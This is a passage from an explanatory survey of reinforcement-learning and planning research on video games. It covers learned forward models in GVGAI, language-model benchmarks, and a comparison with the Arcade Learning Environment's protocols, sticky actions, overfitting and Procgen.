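| 50 | 87% | 93% | 4 | 25 |
| 100 | 93% | 90% | 22 | 30 |

After 100 frames, transfer no longer improved accuracy, but the agent still explored more. Braylan and Miikkulainen suggest that the old models were better at the predictions that mattered most. For example, an agent that has never touched a spike in Labyrinth may still expect it to be deadly if unfamiliar objects killed the avatar in other games.

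This is direct evidence that experience with some GVGAI games can speed up learning in others, which the learning track never tested. However, the experiment does not show that transfer helps an agent win, because it measured predictions and exploration, and the researchers left the pursuit of high scores to later work.

### General rules with exceptions

Dockhorn and Apeldoorn (2018) tested a learned forward model under the learning track's 2017 rules, which allowed five minutes of training per game. Their agent stored what it had learned as a hierarchy of rules, with general rules at the top and exceptions below. A general rule might be that "right" moves the avatar one tile right, with the exception that it stays put if a wall is in the way. Such a hierarchy can be useful after very little practice because the agent can start with the general rule and add exceptions as it finds them.

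Liu reports that this agent beat the winner of the 2017 competition but did far worse than the best planners, which had the true forward model. Beating the 2017 winner is a modest achievement, since that winner finished only 6 points ahead of a random agent. But every entrant worked under the same five-minute limit, so the result suggests that learning a game's rules makes good use of limited practice.

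This agent built on an earlier one by Apeldoorn and Kern-Isberner (2017), which also learned quickly. The earlier agent won more than half its plays of Camel Race within the first 100 ticks, while standard Q-learning never won in that time. Liu adds that deep reinforcement learning overtakes the rule hierarchies when agents have longer to train, but she cites no experiment that ran both on the same games.

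### Predicting one tile at a time

Researchers at Queen Mary University of London and their collaborators developed a simpler model, which predicts each tile of the map from the tiles around it. They began with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (2019) points out that this makes learning much easier, because a 30-by-30 grid has 2⁹⁰⁰ possible states but a 3-by-3 neighbourhood has only 512. Each tick of the game also provides 900 examples to learn from.

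*Learning Local Forward Models* (2019) applied the idea to Sokoban, and Dockhorn and Lucas based their agent for the 2020 learning track on it. The agent divides the screenshot into tiles and records, for each tile, the tiles in a cross around it, the action taken, and what the tile becomes.

In this example, a corridor contains, from left to right, a wall, a key, a floor tile, the avatar and another wall, with more walls above and below. The agent moves left twice. The first three rows below come from the first move and the last row from the second.

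| Tile now | Tile to its left | Tile to its right | Action | Tile one tick later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Key | Avatar | Left | Avatar |
| Avatar | Floor | Wall | Left | Floor |
| Key | Wall | Floor | Left | Key |
| Key | Wall | Avatar | Left | Avatar |

The agent trains a decision tree on such examples, which makes a prediction through a series of simple questions about the tiles and the action. The first and last rows suggest the rule that if the avatar is on the tile to the right and the action is "left", this tile becomes the avatar. The agent must also bump into a wall to learn that walls are an exception. It can then apply the rule anywhere in any maze. With four kinds of tile, five tiles in the cross and five actions, there are at most 4⁵ × 5 = 5,120 cases to learn, however large the maze is.

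Games such as Sokoban require a wider cross. When the avatar pushes a box, the box lands two tiles from where the avatar stood, so a model that looks only one tile away cannot predict the box's arrival.

A second model predicts the reward from the number of each kind of tile before and after a move, and from how many of each appeared or disappeared. In the example, the second move removes the only key. If this earned 5 points in training, the model learns to predict 5 points when a key disappears. Dockhorn and Lucas also added 1,000 to the reward for a winning move and subtracted 1,000 for a losing one, so that the planner would prioritize winning.

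Random play produced poor training data. In GoldDigger, for instance, a random agent never reached the gold coins. So Dockhorn and Lucas made their agent seek out tile patterns it had not seen before. They also mirrored and rotated the two practice levels to create additional ones.

### Perfect play in a maze, failure among monsters

On both practice levels of WaterPuzzle, the agent averaged the maximum of 15 points. DQN, A2C and PPO averaged at most 1 point. OLETS, which used the true forward model, averaged 15 on one level and 11 on the other. The hidden levels were not yet available, so Dockhorn and Lucas tested generalisation on six other games. The table shows the share of its 20 plays on each level that the agent won.

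| Game | Practised levels (0 and 1) | New levels (2, 3 and 4) | Best result by a planner on any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 20% |
| LabyrinthDual | 100%, 100% | 100%, 75%, 100% | 0% |
| Bait | 100%, 30% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 40% |
| Sokoban | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 5% | 20% |
| Boulder Dash | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Zelda | 5%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 5% |

The agent won 115 of 120 plays on levels of the two maze games that it had never practised. Deep learning agents with dual observation had failed on the hidden WaterPuzzle mazes, apparently because they had learned routes through the practice mazes. A tile model contains no route, so the agent works out a new one for each maze.

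The comparison with the planners does not show that a learned model is better than the true one. In games that seemed free of chance, Dockhorn and Lucas's agent kept its search tree from one tick to the next and so searched further and further ahead. As far as Dockhorn and Lucas knew, the sample planners did nothing similar. The planners also did suspiciously badly. OLETS won no plays of Boulder Dash in this comparison but 56% in later tests by Li and colleagues. It may have had too little computing time, or the levels may have differed.

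The agent failed for several reasons. In Sokoban, the picture looks the same whether the avatar stands on plain floor or on a target, so the game appears random to the agent even though it involves no chance. In TreasureKeeper, the agent learned to run from monsters but never learned to block their way to the treasure, which requires planning far ahead.

The method itself handles randomly moving enemies poorly because the model predicts each tile separately, so a simulated enemy can vanish or multiply. Suppose an enemy moves to one of four neighbouring tiles at random. The model gives each tile a 25% chance of containing it, then decides on each tile independently. Exactly one enemy remains with probability 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 42%. The enemy disappears 32% of the time and becomes two or more 26% of the time. In such games the agent planned five ticks ahead, and only about 1% of simulations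 that long would contain exactly one enemy throughout.

In some games, nearby tiles are also not enough to predict what happens next. *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* gives Aliens and Missile Command as examples where local learning does not work. In Aliens, this may be because an alien acts only every third tick, and a single picture doesn't show whether the next tick is one of those. In Missile Command, a missile's direction depends on a city that may be on the other side of the screen.

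Bamford and Lucas showed in 2020 that neural networks can learn the local rules of games without chance very accurately. Their networks perfectly predicted many of the ten games they tested, including on levels of a different size from those in training. Dockhorn and Lucas had planned to enter their agent in the 2020 competition, but none of the five entries on record used a learned forward model. How their agent would have done on the hidden WaterPuzzle levels is therefore unknown.

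### Inferring the rules in VGDL itself

Tsividis and colleagues took the idea furthest in 2021 with EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent). It looks for a VGDL description that explains what it has seen and uses that description as its forward model.

EMPA compares possible descriptions by Bayesian inference:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

Here θ is a possible set of rules, and s and a are the states and actions so far. All sets of rules start out equally likely. When objects collide, the agent multiplies the probability of each set of rules by 1 − ε if it correctly accounts for what happens, and by ε, a small number, if it doesn't. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent is trying to work out whether a yellow block disappears when touched or blocks the way. If the agent touches the block and it disappears, the first explanation becomes 99 times as likely as the second.

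Because one collision reveals a lot, EMPA explores by planning a collision between each pair of object types that it hasn't yet seen touch. If picking up an item changes what the avatar carries, EMPA tests the avatar's collisions again, since a door may now open. Once it has a likely way to win, it divides the task into smaller goals. If the game ends when no diamonds are left, each diamond collected and each step towards the nearest one count as progress.

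The researchers tested EMPA, Double DQN, Rainbow and 300 people on the same 90 games. They started with 27 games, 17 of them from GVGAI, and created the rest by altering the objects or rules of those 27. Every object appeared as a plain coloured square, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. The people knew the controls but not the rules.

To compare players, the researchers multiplied the share of levels each player completed by the number completed per step. A player who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. That is about 156 times the score of a player who finishes four of the five in 100,000 steps, which is 0.8 × 4/100,000 = 0.000032.

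On this measure, EMPA did better than people in roughly two thirds of the games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs in 79 of the 90. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps to finish the first two levels and never finished the rest. People and EMPA touched deadly objects a few times before avoiding them, while Double DQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times.

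### How much of the work does the built-in knowledge do?

EMPA had several large advantages over an ordinary learning agent:

- It received a list of objects, their positions and their collisions instead of a picture.
- It considered only rules that VGDL can express, with 14 types of interaction, and assumed that each game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.
- It knew from the start which object was the avatar, what the avatar could shoot and which objects were walls.
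- It assumed that a given collision always has the same effect, unless something the avatar carries changes it.

The games were written in the same language as EMPA's guesses, so the possibilities it considered usually included the right description or something close to it. But Tsividis and colleagues calculate that a game with ten kinds of object could have more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different descriptions, so EMPA still had many to rule out.

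Tsividis and colleagues reply that people also bring knowledge to a new game, such as the expectation that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that their aim was to model how people learn. They do not consider the deep networks, which start without such knowledge, serious rivals. This is a reasonable defence of EMPA as a model of human learning, but people do not start a new game knowing VGDL's list of interaction types. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

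They also tested versions of EMPA with parts removed. When they removed either its planned exploration or its methods for dividing up goals, the agent won no levels in many games. Knowledge of VGDL was therefore not enough by itself. But every version kept that knowledge, so these tests cannot show how much of EMPA's success depended on it.

EMPA would also have struggled with the competition's time limits. It needed few steps, but the games waited for it to choose each move, and it could spend up to 24 hours computing on each game.

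### Giving language models the rules

Botos and colleagues made language models discover the rules for themselves. GVGAI-LLM, which Li and colleagues first published in 2025, gives the model the rules, so it doesn't test whether a model can discover them.

At every tick, the benchmark gives the model the level as a grid of text characters, a list of what each character stands for, the avatar's position and the available actions. A program translates the VGDL rules into English. For example, it translates `avatar key > killSprite` to say that when the avatar touches the key, the key disappears and the avatar then has it. The model replies with one action. In the standard test, the prompt omits the model's earlier moves, and each decision uses about 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, or pieces of text.

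Li and colleagues first ran GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 540 levels of 118 games. It won about 10% of its plays and never won 477 of the levels. They then compared nine models on six games. The table shows some of the win rates from the 2026 version of the paper, for the three games not covered earlier. The last column is for Sokoban levels designed by people.

| Agent | Escape | Sokoban | Human-designed Sokoban |
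|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 44% | 52% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 28% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 68% | 4% |
| DeepSeek R3.2 | 60% | 56% | 24% |
| OLETS (planner) | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search (planner) | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| PPO | 12% | 12% | 0% |

The best language models beat the planners in all three games, although the planners had a simulator. All three are puzzles in which a player can think ahead without much time pressure. But in Aliens, all the planners won every play, while no language model won more than 80% of its plays.

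The models often failed by walking into a wall that separated the avatar from a key. They bumped into walls for an average of 137 consecutive steps in plays they lost, compared with 14 in plays they won. The standard test makes this more likely because a model with no record of its last move can't detect that it is repeating it. But giving six of the models a history of the game did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate in Aliens rose from 16% to 64%, while o3-mini's in Zelda fell from 72% to 40%, and neither change was statistically significant after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

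The benchmark also reports two measures that are harder to interpret than win rates. The "meaningful step ratio" is the share of actions that change the score or the map, excluding moves that undo each other. It measures activity more than skill. In Bomberman, 86% of GPT-4o mini's steps were meaningful, but it never won. Step efficiency compares the average length of winning plays with the longest play on the level. The paper lists an efficiency of 0.705 for GPT-4o mini in Aliens, although that set of results shows no wins, so the published figures cannot all follow the published formula.

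### Scoring players on how quickly they learn the rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark of small interactive games that also hide their rules. The player has to find out how each game works and what its goal is. This task is similar to GVGAI's, but the benchmark is not part of GVGAI and does not use VGDL.

The scoring resembles the measure that Tsividis and colleagues used. For each level a player completes, the benchmark counts every action, including those spent exploring, and compares the count with a human baseline. A level can score up to 115%, and the benchmark averages the scores for whole games into a total between 0% and 100%. A player can therefore finish every level and still get a low total if it needed far more actions than people do.

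## How does GVGAI differ from the Arcade Learning Environment as a test of generalisation?

Researchers using the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) usually train and score an agent on exactly the same Atari game, whereas the GVGAI learning track scores agents on levels they have not practised. GVGAI is therefore better designed to detect an agent that has memorised its practice levels. ALE is faster and much more widely used, and its users have since found ways to test how agents cope with changes to a game.

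### The Atari games and the usual protocol

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes software that connects agents to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The games run on an emulator, a program that imitates the console. At each step the agent receives a picture of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses one of 18 joystick moves. Its reward is normally the change in score.

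In the original Arcade Learning Environment experiments, an agent learned a game over 5,000 episodes, then played 500 more without learning. Its score was the average over those 500. Bellemare and colleagues chose their algorithms' settings on five games and then ran them on 50 others. This tests whether a learning method works on games its designers did not tune it for, but not whether a trained agent can play a new game, because the method trained a new agent on each test game. The 2017 learning track also made one program learn several games from scratch, but it hid two levels of each game during training.

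In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) report that some later researchers did not keep the tuning and test games apart, and tuned their settings on the whole collection or even separately for each game. Machado and colleagues recommend going back to the split. They also recommend dropping the separate test phase and reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes, at several points up to 200 million frames (about 38 days of play at normal speed). This average is a good measure of how quickly and steadily an agent learns, but it includes no unfamiliar levels.

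### High scores from memorised moves

The Atari console had no source of random numbers, and the ALE was originally deterministic too. Every episode of a game began in the same state, and the same moves always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by repeating a good sequence of moves without responding to the screen.

Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute to show how far this could go. It stores the action sequences it has tried in a tree, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better sequence. In an earlier comparison that used a different protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

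Their remedy is "sticky actions". At each frame, the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new choice. If a memorised sequence changes action ten times, the chance that all ten changes happen on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Unlike an agent that only replays a sequence, one that responds to the screen can correct for a late move. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames.

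| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, the Brute's scores collapsed in every game, while DQN's hardly changed. DQN had therefore learned more than a fixed sequence of moves. But sticky actions only disturb the timing of an agent's moves in a game it already knows. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) call this kind of remedy superficial because the agent still meets nearly identical situations.

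### Testing agents on other versions of a game

Many Atari games came with switches for alternative modes and difficulties. Machado and colleagues added these modes and difficulties to the ALE, giving it 414 versions of 48 games. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used 13 of these versions, from four games, to test generalisation. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default version of each game, then tested it on the other versions without further learning. Each result is an average over five training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

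They repeated the experiment with two standard methods for reducing overfitting. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that the network cannot rely on a few units, and ℓ2 regularisation penalises large weights. The last column of the table gives the score of an agent trained for 50 million frames on the test version itself.

| Test version | What changes | DQN from default version | With dropout and ℓ2 | DQN trained on test version |
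|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 1 | More and faster vehicles, including buses | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, mode 1, difficulty 1 | As above, and a collision sends the player back to the start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, mode 4 | Vehicles change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Hero, mode 1 | Starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 1,425.2 |
| Hero, mode 2 | Starts at a later level | 33.9 | 30.0 | 326.1 |
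| Breakout, mode 12 | Bricks are invisible until the ball hits one | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1 | Shields move from side to side | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1, difficulty 1 | As above, with a wider ship | 140.4 | 146.0 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 | Aliens are invisible until the player hits one | 179.0 | 290.0 | 518.0 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road. DQN scored 31.4 on the default version, but only half as much when the vehicles changed speed and almost nothing when there were more vehicles. Farebrother and colleagues note that "go up and avoid the cars" works in every version, so DQN had evidently learned a narrower strategy. In some versions, its score rose early in training and then fell as the agent adapted more closely to the default game.

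Hero is the closest match to GVGAI's hidden levels. The player works through a series of mazes, and an agent trained on the default version reached level 3 or 4. Mode 1 starts at level 5, so its mazes were new to the agent, whose score fell from about 9,000 to 82. The later mazes are also harder, but the difficulty cannot explain the whole drop, since an agent trained on them scored 1,425.

Dropout and ℓ2 regularisation raised the average in seven of the nine versions, though several differences were small compared with the variation between runs. They helped more when the agent could continue training. In Freeway's mode 1, an agent that started from the regularised network averaged 25.4 after 50 million more frames, while an agent trained only on mode 1 averaged 7.5 after 100 million. DQN had therefore learned something useful for the new version, even though it could not play that version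 straight away.

### Comparing the two point by point

| | ALE | GVGAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen material | None in the usual protocol; other versions of 48 games | Usually five levels per game, two or three of them hidden in the learning track |
| Rules and rewards | Fixed, apart from the built-in modes | Text files that anyone can edit |
| Games | 60 in the standard collection | 140 single-player games by July 2019 |
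| Randomness | None originally; sticky actions since 2017 | Part of the rules in most games |
| What the agent can receive | Screen or the console's memory | Screen, or a list of objects in the 2017 interface |
| Forward model | Saving and restoring the emulator's state | Planning tracks only |
| Human scores | Beginner's scores for some games in the original paper | None in the learning track's results |

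GVGAI users can change any rule or reward in a game, whereas ALE users can only choose among the versions that Atari's programmers made. But those programmers were not designing tests for AI, so they could not favour a particular method. Bellemare and colleagues consider this independence essential and criticise contests whose tasks come from the research community. GVGAI's games come from that community, and in 2020 the group that ran the learning track also developed a learning method for it.

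Sticky actions add the same kind of randomness to every Atari game, whereas randomness in GVGAI depends on each game's rules. WaterPuzzle and Missile Command have no randomness, and only tests on their hidden levels showed which agents had memorised a route.

An ALE agent can read the console's 128 bytes of memory, but the bytes don't identify the objects in the game. In the original ALE experiments, agents that used the memory did no better overall than the best agents that used the screen. GVGAI's 2017 interface listed the objects, so researchers could study learning separately from vision.

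Because the ALE can save and restore a game, it also supports planning. Bellemare and colleagues tested two planners, which beat all their learning agents and simple baselines in 49 of 55 games. In Asterix, the better planner scored 290,700, compared with 987 for the best learning agent. But the planners took about 15 seconds per move, while GVGAI allows 40 milliseconds.

GVGAI Gym runs far more slowly than the ALE. In 2012 the ALE could already produce up to 6,000 frames per second, or 200 million frames in about nine hours, excluding the time an agent needs to learn. At the 19 frames per second that Griddly's developers measured for GVGAI Gym, the same number would take about four months. Balla's and Justesen's teams saved time by running many copies at once, but few entrants had the computers to do so.

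The ALE uses Atari games that were sold commercially, and they have details that research games often lack. In the original Space Invaders, the aliens speed up as their numbers fall, while those in GVGAI's Aliens keep a constant speed. Liu concedes that the ALE has the better games. Torrado and colleagues add that some GVGAI games are hard for people to play, and that readers know GVGAI's games less well and so have less sense of what a score means.

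**Human scores.** The original human scores for ALE come from one beginner who played each selected game five times, so they are a weak baseline. In Asterix the beginner averaged 620, while an agent that made the same move throughout scored 650. GVGAI's learning track had no human comparison, though Tsividis and colleagues later provided a partial one by testing 300 people on games written in VGDL.

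By 2017, hundreds of papers had used the ALE, so researchers could compare a new method with many published results. GVGAI was popular for planning, with more than 200 agents submitted by 2018, but its learning track never drew more than five entries in a year. The ALE's popularity may also have hurt results on GVGAI, because Torrado and colleagues used algorithms with settings tuned for Atari games.

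### Frogs and Freeway

Frogs and Freeway both involve crossing a busy road. DQN scored 0 in Frogs and more than 30 in Freeway, but the two games use different scales. Frogs ends after one successful crossing, so a perfect agent scores 1. In Freeway, the chicken returns to the bottom of the screen after each crossing and can cross again until time runs out, so a score of 32 means 32 crossings.

Farebrother and colleagues write that the player in Freeway scores only at the top of the screen. Bellemare and colleagues also list Freeway among the games with rare rewards, and their random agent scored close to zero. Torrado and colleagues are therefore probably wrong to suggest that learning agents do well in Freeway because it awards points for every lane.

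A better explanation is that mistakes in Freeway do little harm. In the default version, a vehicle only knocks the chicken back one lane, so an agent that keeps moving up will eventually get across and find the reward. In Frogs, the agents seem to have learned to stay away from the road.

The amount of training also differed. Torrado's agents trained for one million frames. In Machado's experiments, DQN averaged 13.8 points in the Atari game Freeway after 10 million frames and 31.7 after 50 million. The frame counts are not directly comparable, because Atari agents usually repeat each action for four or five frames, so 10 million frames are 2 to 2.5 million decisions.

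Similar scores can be even more misleading. A2C scored 1,200 in GVGAI's Seaquest and DQN scored about 1,400 in Atari's, but in the GVGAI version, delivering four divers once earns 1,000 points.

### Does GVGAI solve overfitting?

GVGAI's hidden levels offer a way to detect overfitting, which the usual ALE protocol does not. Liu writes that GVGAI "offers a solution to overfitting", but hidden levels do not stop an agent from memorising its practice levels, and most of the agents that Balla and colleagues trained did little more than memorise theirs.

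The learning track was also a rather weak test of generalisation. Three hidden levels are a small sample, and in 2018 and 2020 some of them closely resembled practice levels. Outside the competition, the framework's levels are public, so a researcher can keep adjusting an agent until it does well on the levels meant for testing.

Two practice levels may also be too few for any standard algorithm to generalise from. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 to 100,000 generated levels of 16 other games. In some games, the agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they played new ones about as well as those they had practised. If every agent fails after two levels, the results show that the task is hard but not which methods are better.

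Researchers can also overfit to a fixed collection of games by choosing methods and settings that suit it. Goodman and colleagues attribute overfitting in the ALE to its finite set of games, their few levels and the lack of randomness. GVGAI's planning competition avoided the first problem by adding secret games every year, but the learning track lost that advantage in 2018, when its organisers began publishing the games before the deadline and hiding only the maps.

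These are arguably faults of the competition rather than the software, since users can write new games and generate new levels, as Liu and Torrado both stress. But training on generated levels can replace one kind of overfitting with another. The Frogs agents that Justesen's team trained on generated levels failed on every human-designed level.

Generating whole games is less proven, but people can write new ones by hand, as the organisers did for the planning tracks. A learning contest on secret games, with plenty of training time and a program that generated practice levels, would have been a much stronger test. The organisers never ran one, and the slow software would have made it take a lot of computing time.

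### Procgen, Obstacle Tower and Sonic

Other researchers also built tests with separate practice and test levels.

| Test | Games | Practice material | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonic benchmark (2018) | The Sonic the Hedgehog series | Some of the original levels | Other original levels |
| Obstacle Tower (2019) | One three-dimensional game | 100 generated towers | Five new towers, with a new visual style in the harder test |
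| Procgen (2019) | 16 two-dimensional games | Usually 500 generated levels per game | New levels from the same generators |

*Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), which introduced the Sonic benchmark, is mainly about whether experience on some levels helps an agent learn others faster. The levels come from commercial games, like those in the ALE, but there are few of them. Cobbe and colleagues report that agents struggled to generalise from so few levels and that progress was hard to measure. GVGAI's learning track had the same difficulty, with even fewer levels.

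In Obstacle Tower (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), the player climbs through floors of locked doors, puzzles and enemies. The game generates each floor's layout, lighting and textures. In the harder test, agents train on towers in two visual styles and are tested on a third, so an agent may know how doors work but fail to recognise one that looks different. No learning agent came near the level of the people Juliani and colleagues tested.

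Procgen comes closest to what GVGAI's defenders had in mind. Cobbe and colleagues write that the GVGAI experiments by Justesen's team directly inspired two of its games, Miner and Leaper. Procgen avoids several of GVGAI's practical problems. Every game has the same screen size and the same 15 actions, and one processor core can run thousands of steps per second. The games are deterministic, so the variety comes from the levels.

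Cobbe and colleagues also used Procgen to imitate the ALE's usual protocol. They trained agents on levels in a fixed order, and each episode started at the first level and ended when the agent failed. In most games the agents learned to play the first several levels well. Putting the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen's standard test has the same weakness as Justesen's generated levels, because the practice and test levels come from the same generator. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 contest that also tested entries on four additional games that the organisers had kept secret. This revived the use of secret games, which GVGAI's learning track had dropped two years earlier.

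Researchers have continued to use Procgen. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) trained agents on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games, then gave them extra practice in situations generated by a learned model. In 2026, Keshari used Procgen to study how to measure generalisation. Other studies that year used generated levels of Super Mario Bros. and mazes for a simulated robot, while ARC-AGI-3 tested players on games with unknown rules. Researchers still used VGDL games in 2025 and 2026, but mainly to test how well language models play games they have not been trained on.
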